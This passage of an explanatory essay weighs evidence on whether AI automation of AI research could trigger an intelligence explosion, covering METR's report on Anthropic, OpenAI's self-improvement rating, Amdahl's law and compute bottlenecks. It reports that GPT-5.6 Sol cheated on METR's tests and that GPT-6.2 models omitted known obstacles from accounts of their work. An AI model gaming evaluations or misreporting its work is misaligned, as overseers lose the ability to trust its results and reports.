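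Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see.

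#### How close to two?

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it reported a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below 2 times in a private version of the same report, and considered this more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might exceed 2. In September Anthropic again found no sustained doubling, and its published estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

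The difference between 1.9 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It attracts attention because Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably already crossed. A company in this position has reasons to exaggerate its speed to investors and to understate it to regulators.

### What OpenAI means by "High"

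OpenAI rates its models on several dangerous abilities, including self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the November release, rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. No earlier model released by OpenAI had received that rating, and the sister model GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines a model as High if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The next level, Critical, is much closer to Good's machine and requires full automation of AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by an agent that surpasses human research scientists, or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months.

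OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers a question that closely follows the definition, and 27 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. They were judging their employer's product, but loyalty alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

The system card also includes five tests, which Mowshowitz describes. The model has to

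- find out why a failed OpenAI experiment went wrong, from its code and logs;
- write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip;
- cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy;
- improve a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget;
- build models for data-science competitions.

Mowshowitz calls the gain on the third test a huge jump and notes that some other scores fell. All five tests have a definite goal and a result that a computer or an engineer can check, so trial and error works well on them. The model doesn't have to decide what is worth researching in any of them.

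Even on checkable tasks, a model's score may not reflect its ability. In June 2026 METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, but it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

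### Two rejected papers

Tests of AI on research often use published questions, whose answers the model may have already seen. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents questions from research for the NeurIPS conference that was not yet public. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves and produced two papers, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat one of the two attempts produced much the same result.

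Two papers are a small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since. The original researchers may also have preferred their own approach to the questions. Still, the result fits OpenAI's report that people supply most of the ideas. Chen and colleagues divide setting a research direction into checking whether an answer is good and choosing which questions are worth answering. Better tests help only with the checking.

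### Amdahl's law

A company can automate a large part of its research and gain surprisingly little speed. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl explained why in 1967, in an argument about processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Thorstad's bottleneck objection relied on the same rule: if 90 percent of the work becomes instantaneous, the whole is at most ten times faster.

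| Share of work that speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | Overall gain if it is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The first row uses the share of R&D that Claude led in August. The law also shows how employees could feel 12 times as productive while AI made the company only 1.6 times as fast. Both figures would be right if the twelvefold gain applied to about 40 percent of the work.

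Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review now slows the work. Models could review the code too, but the review would then be less independent. OpenAI reported in November that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, which makes human review harder to give up.

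Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but researchers can change the mix. If writing code takes almost no effort, they can run ten small tests of an idea before one large experiment. The law also implies that the last few tasks matter most. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, so a company could see modest gains for years and then a sudden large one.

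### Can more researchers replace more computers?

Experiments are the hardest part of AI research to speed up by thinking, because they need computing power. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much more research a company gets from extra labour if its computing power stays fixed and both inputs start out equally important.

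| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, computing power is a bottleneck. When σ is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computers. The row for σ = 0.5 is Amdahl's law with half the work sped up.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the companies responded by buying far more computing per researcher, they must have found it a good substitute for researchers. Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave a σ of about 2.6, which means that when the relative price of computing halves, companies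 use about six times as much of it per researcher.

Their other model measures computing power by the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that full-size experiments did not become cheap, even though individual calculations did. With this measure, the estimate of σ was about zero, which implies that extra researchers would be almost useless without extra experiments.

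The two models use data from the same companies and years, but their results differ because they make different assumptions about how much a small experiment can reveal about a large model. If small experiments are a reliable guide, automated researchers can keep making progress by running many of them, but if important effects appear only at full size, they have to wait for full-size experiments. With data from four companies over about a decade, Whitfill and Wu could not tell which assumption is more accurate.

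Later evidence doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company had gained both better agents and more computing power. Its staff would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing power, which suggests that computing power is scarcer. METR, however, saw no sign of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its staff had changed their minds about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

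### Do better models make research easier fast enough?

If computing power is no obstacle and AI does all the research, progress speeds up only if better software adds to the research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort doubles. In Jones's equation this return is λ/β, and it is above 1 exactly when the exponent r is. They concluded from past efficiency gains that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

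In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for the return, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The next table shows what that range means if λ is 0.6.

| Return | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.87 | 49 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 months |
| 3.6 | 0.74 | 3.7 months |

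Full automation could speed up AI progress only slightly or explosively. Davidson and Houlden estimated a probability of about 60 percent that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten.

By the same measure, chips have a surprisingly high return of about 5 doublings in density per doubling of research, even though research productivity declined. In the figures from Bloom and colleagues, research rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while density doubled about 21 times. Chip progress did not explode, because chips were not doing the research. Even if they had been, factories would have slowed progress.

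The estimates for software have a weakness, because past efficiency gains came partly from a rapidly growing supply of computers for experiments. If that supply stopped growing, the return to research labour alone would be lower, perhaps below 1. The size of the return therefore depends on the answer to the question that Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

### Forecasts from the same evidence

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argued in September 2026 that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, wrote it with a large group of researchers that included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their main reason is that full automation could greatly enlarge the research workforce. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI, and companies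 could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of an AI system in parallel. Each better model would enlarge this workforce again. The researchers think preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and compress years of progress into months.

They want governments to place auditors inside AI companies, collect figures on automation and the pace of progress, and have the power to limit that pace. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit when people believe AI is powerful, but those companies would also have to obey the limits. The argument about numbers is sound for thinking but weaker for experiments, because making a million copies of an AI does not provide a million sets of chips.

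Anthropic's June essay set out three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people keep control of its direction, or AI takes over the whole process. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*, the company considers a stall unlikely because progress curves have not flattened. That is weak evidence, since an S-curve does not flatten in its early stages. In the middle scenario, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000. By Amdahl's law, that hundredfold gain would require at least 99 percent of the work to speed up.

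Mowshowitz goes further and says that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR found only one change of pace, with a wide margin of error. A company that settles at twice its old speed is still progressing at a constant rate, and an explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

The writer Ramez Naam was much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimating that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger for an explosion to occur. If an explosion begins when each gain leads to an equal gain in the next round, his estimate implies that each gain now leads to one 0.1 to 0.2 times as large. At 0.2, an initial improvement of 10 points leads to further gains of 2, 0.4 and so on, and the total never exceeds 12.5.

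METR's report, published after Naam wrote, makes a weak loop somewhat less likely. It does not refute him, because METR estimated how much AI helps now, while the strength of the loop depends on how much more the next model will help. Measuring that requires several estimates made in the same way on successive models. The rise in the published speed-ups from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 does not show that the loop is getting stronger, because the estimates differ partly in which models they include.
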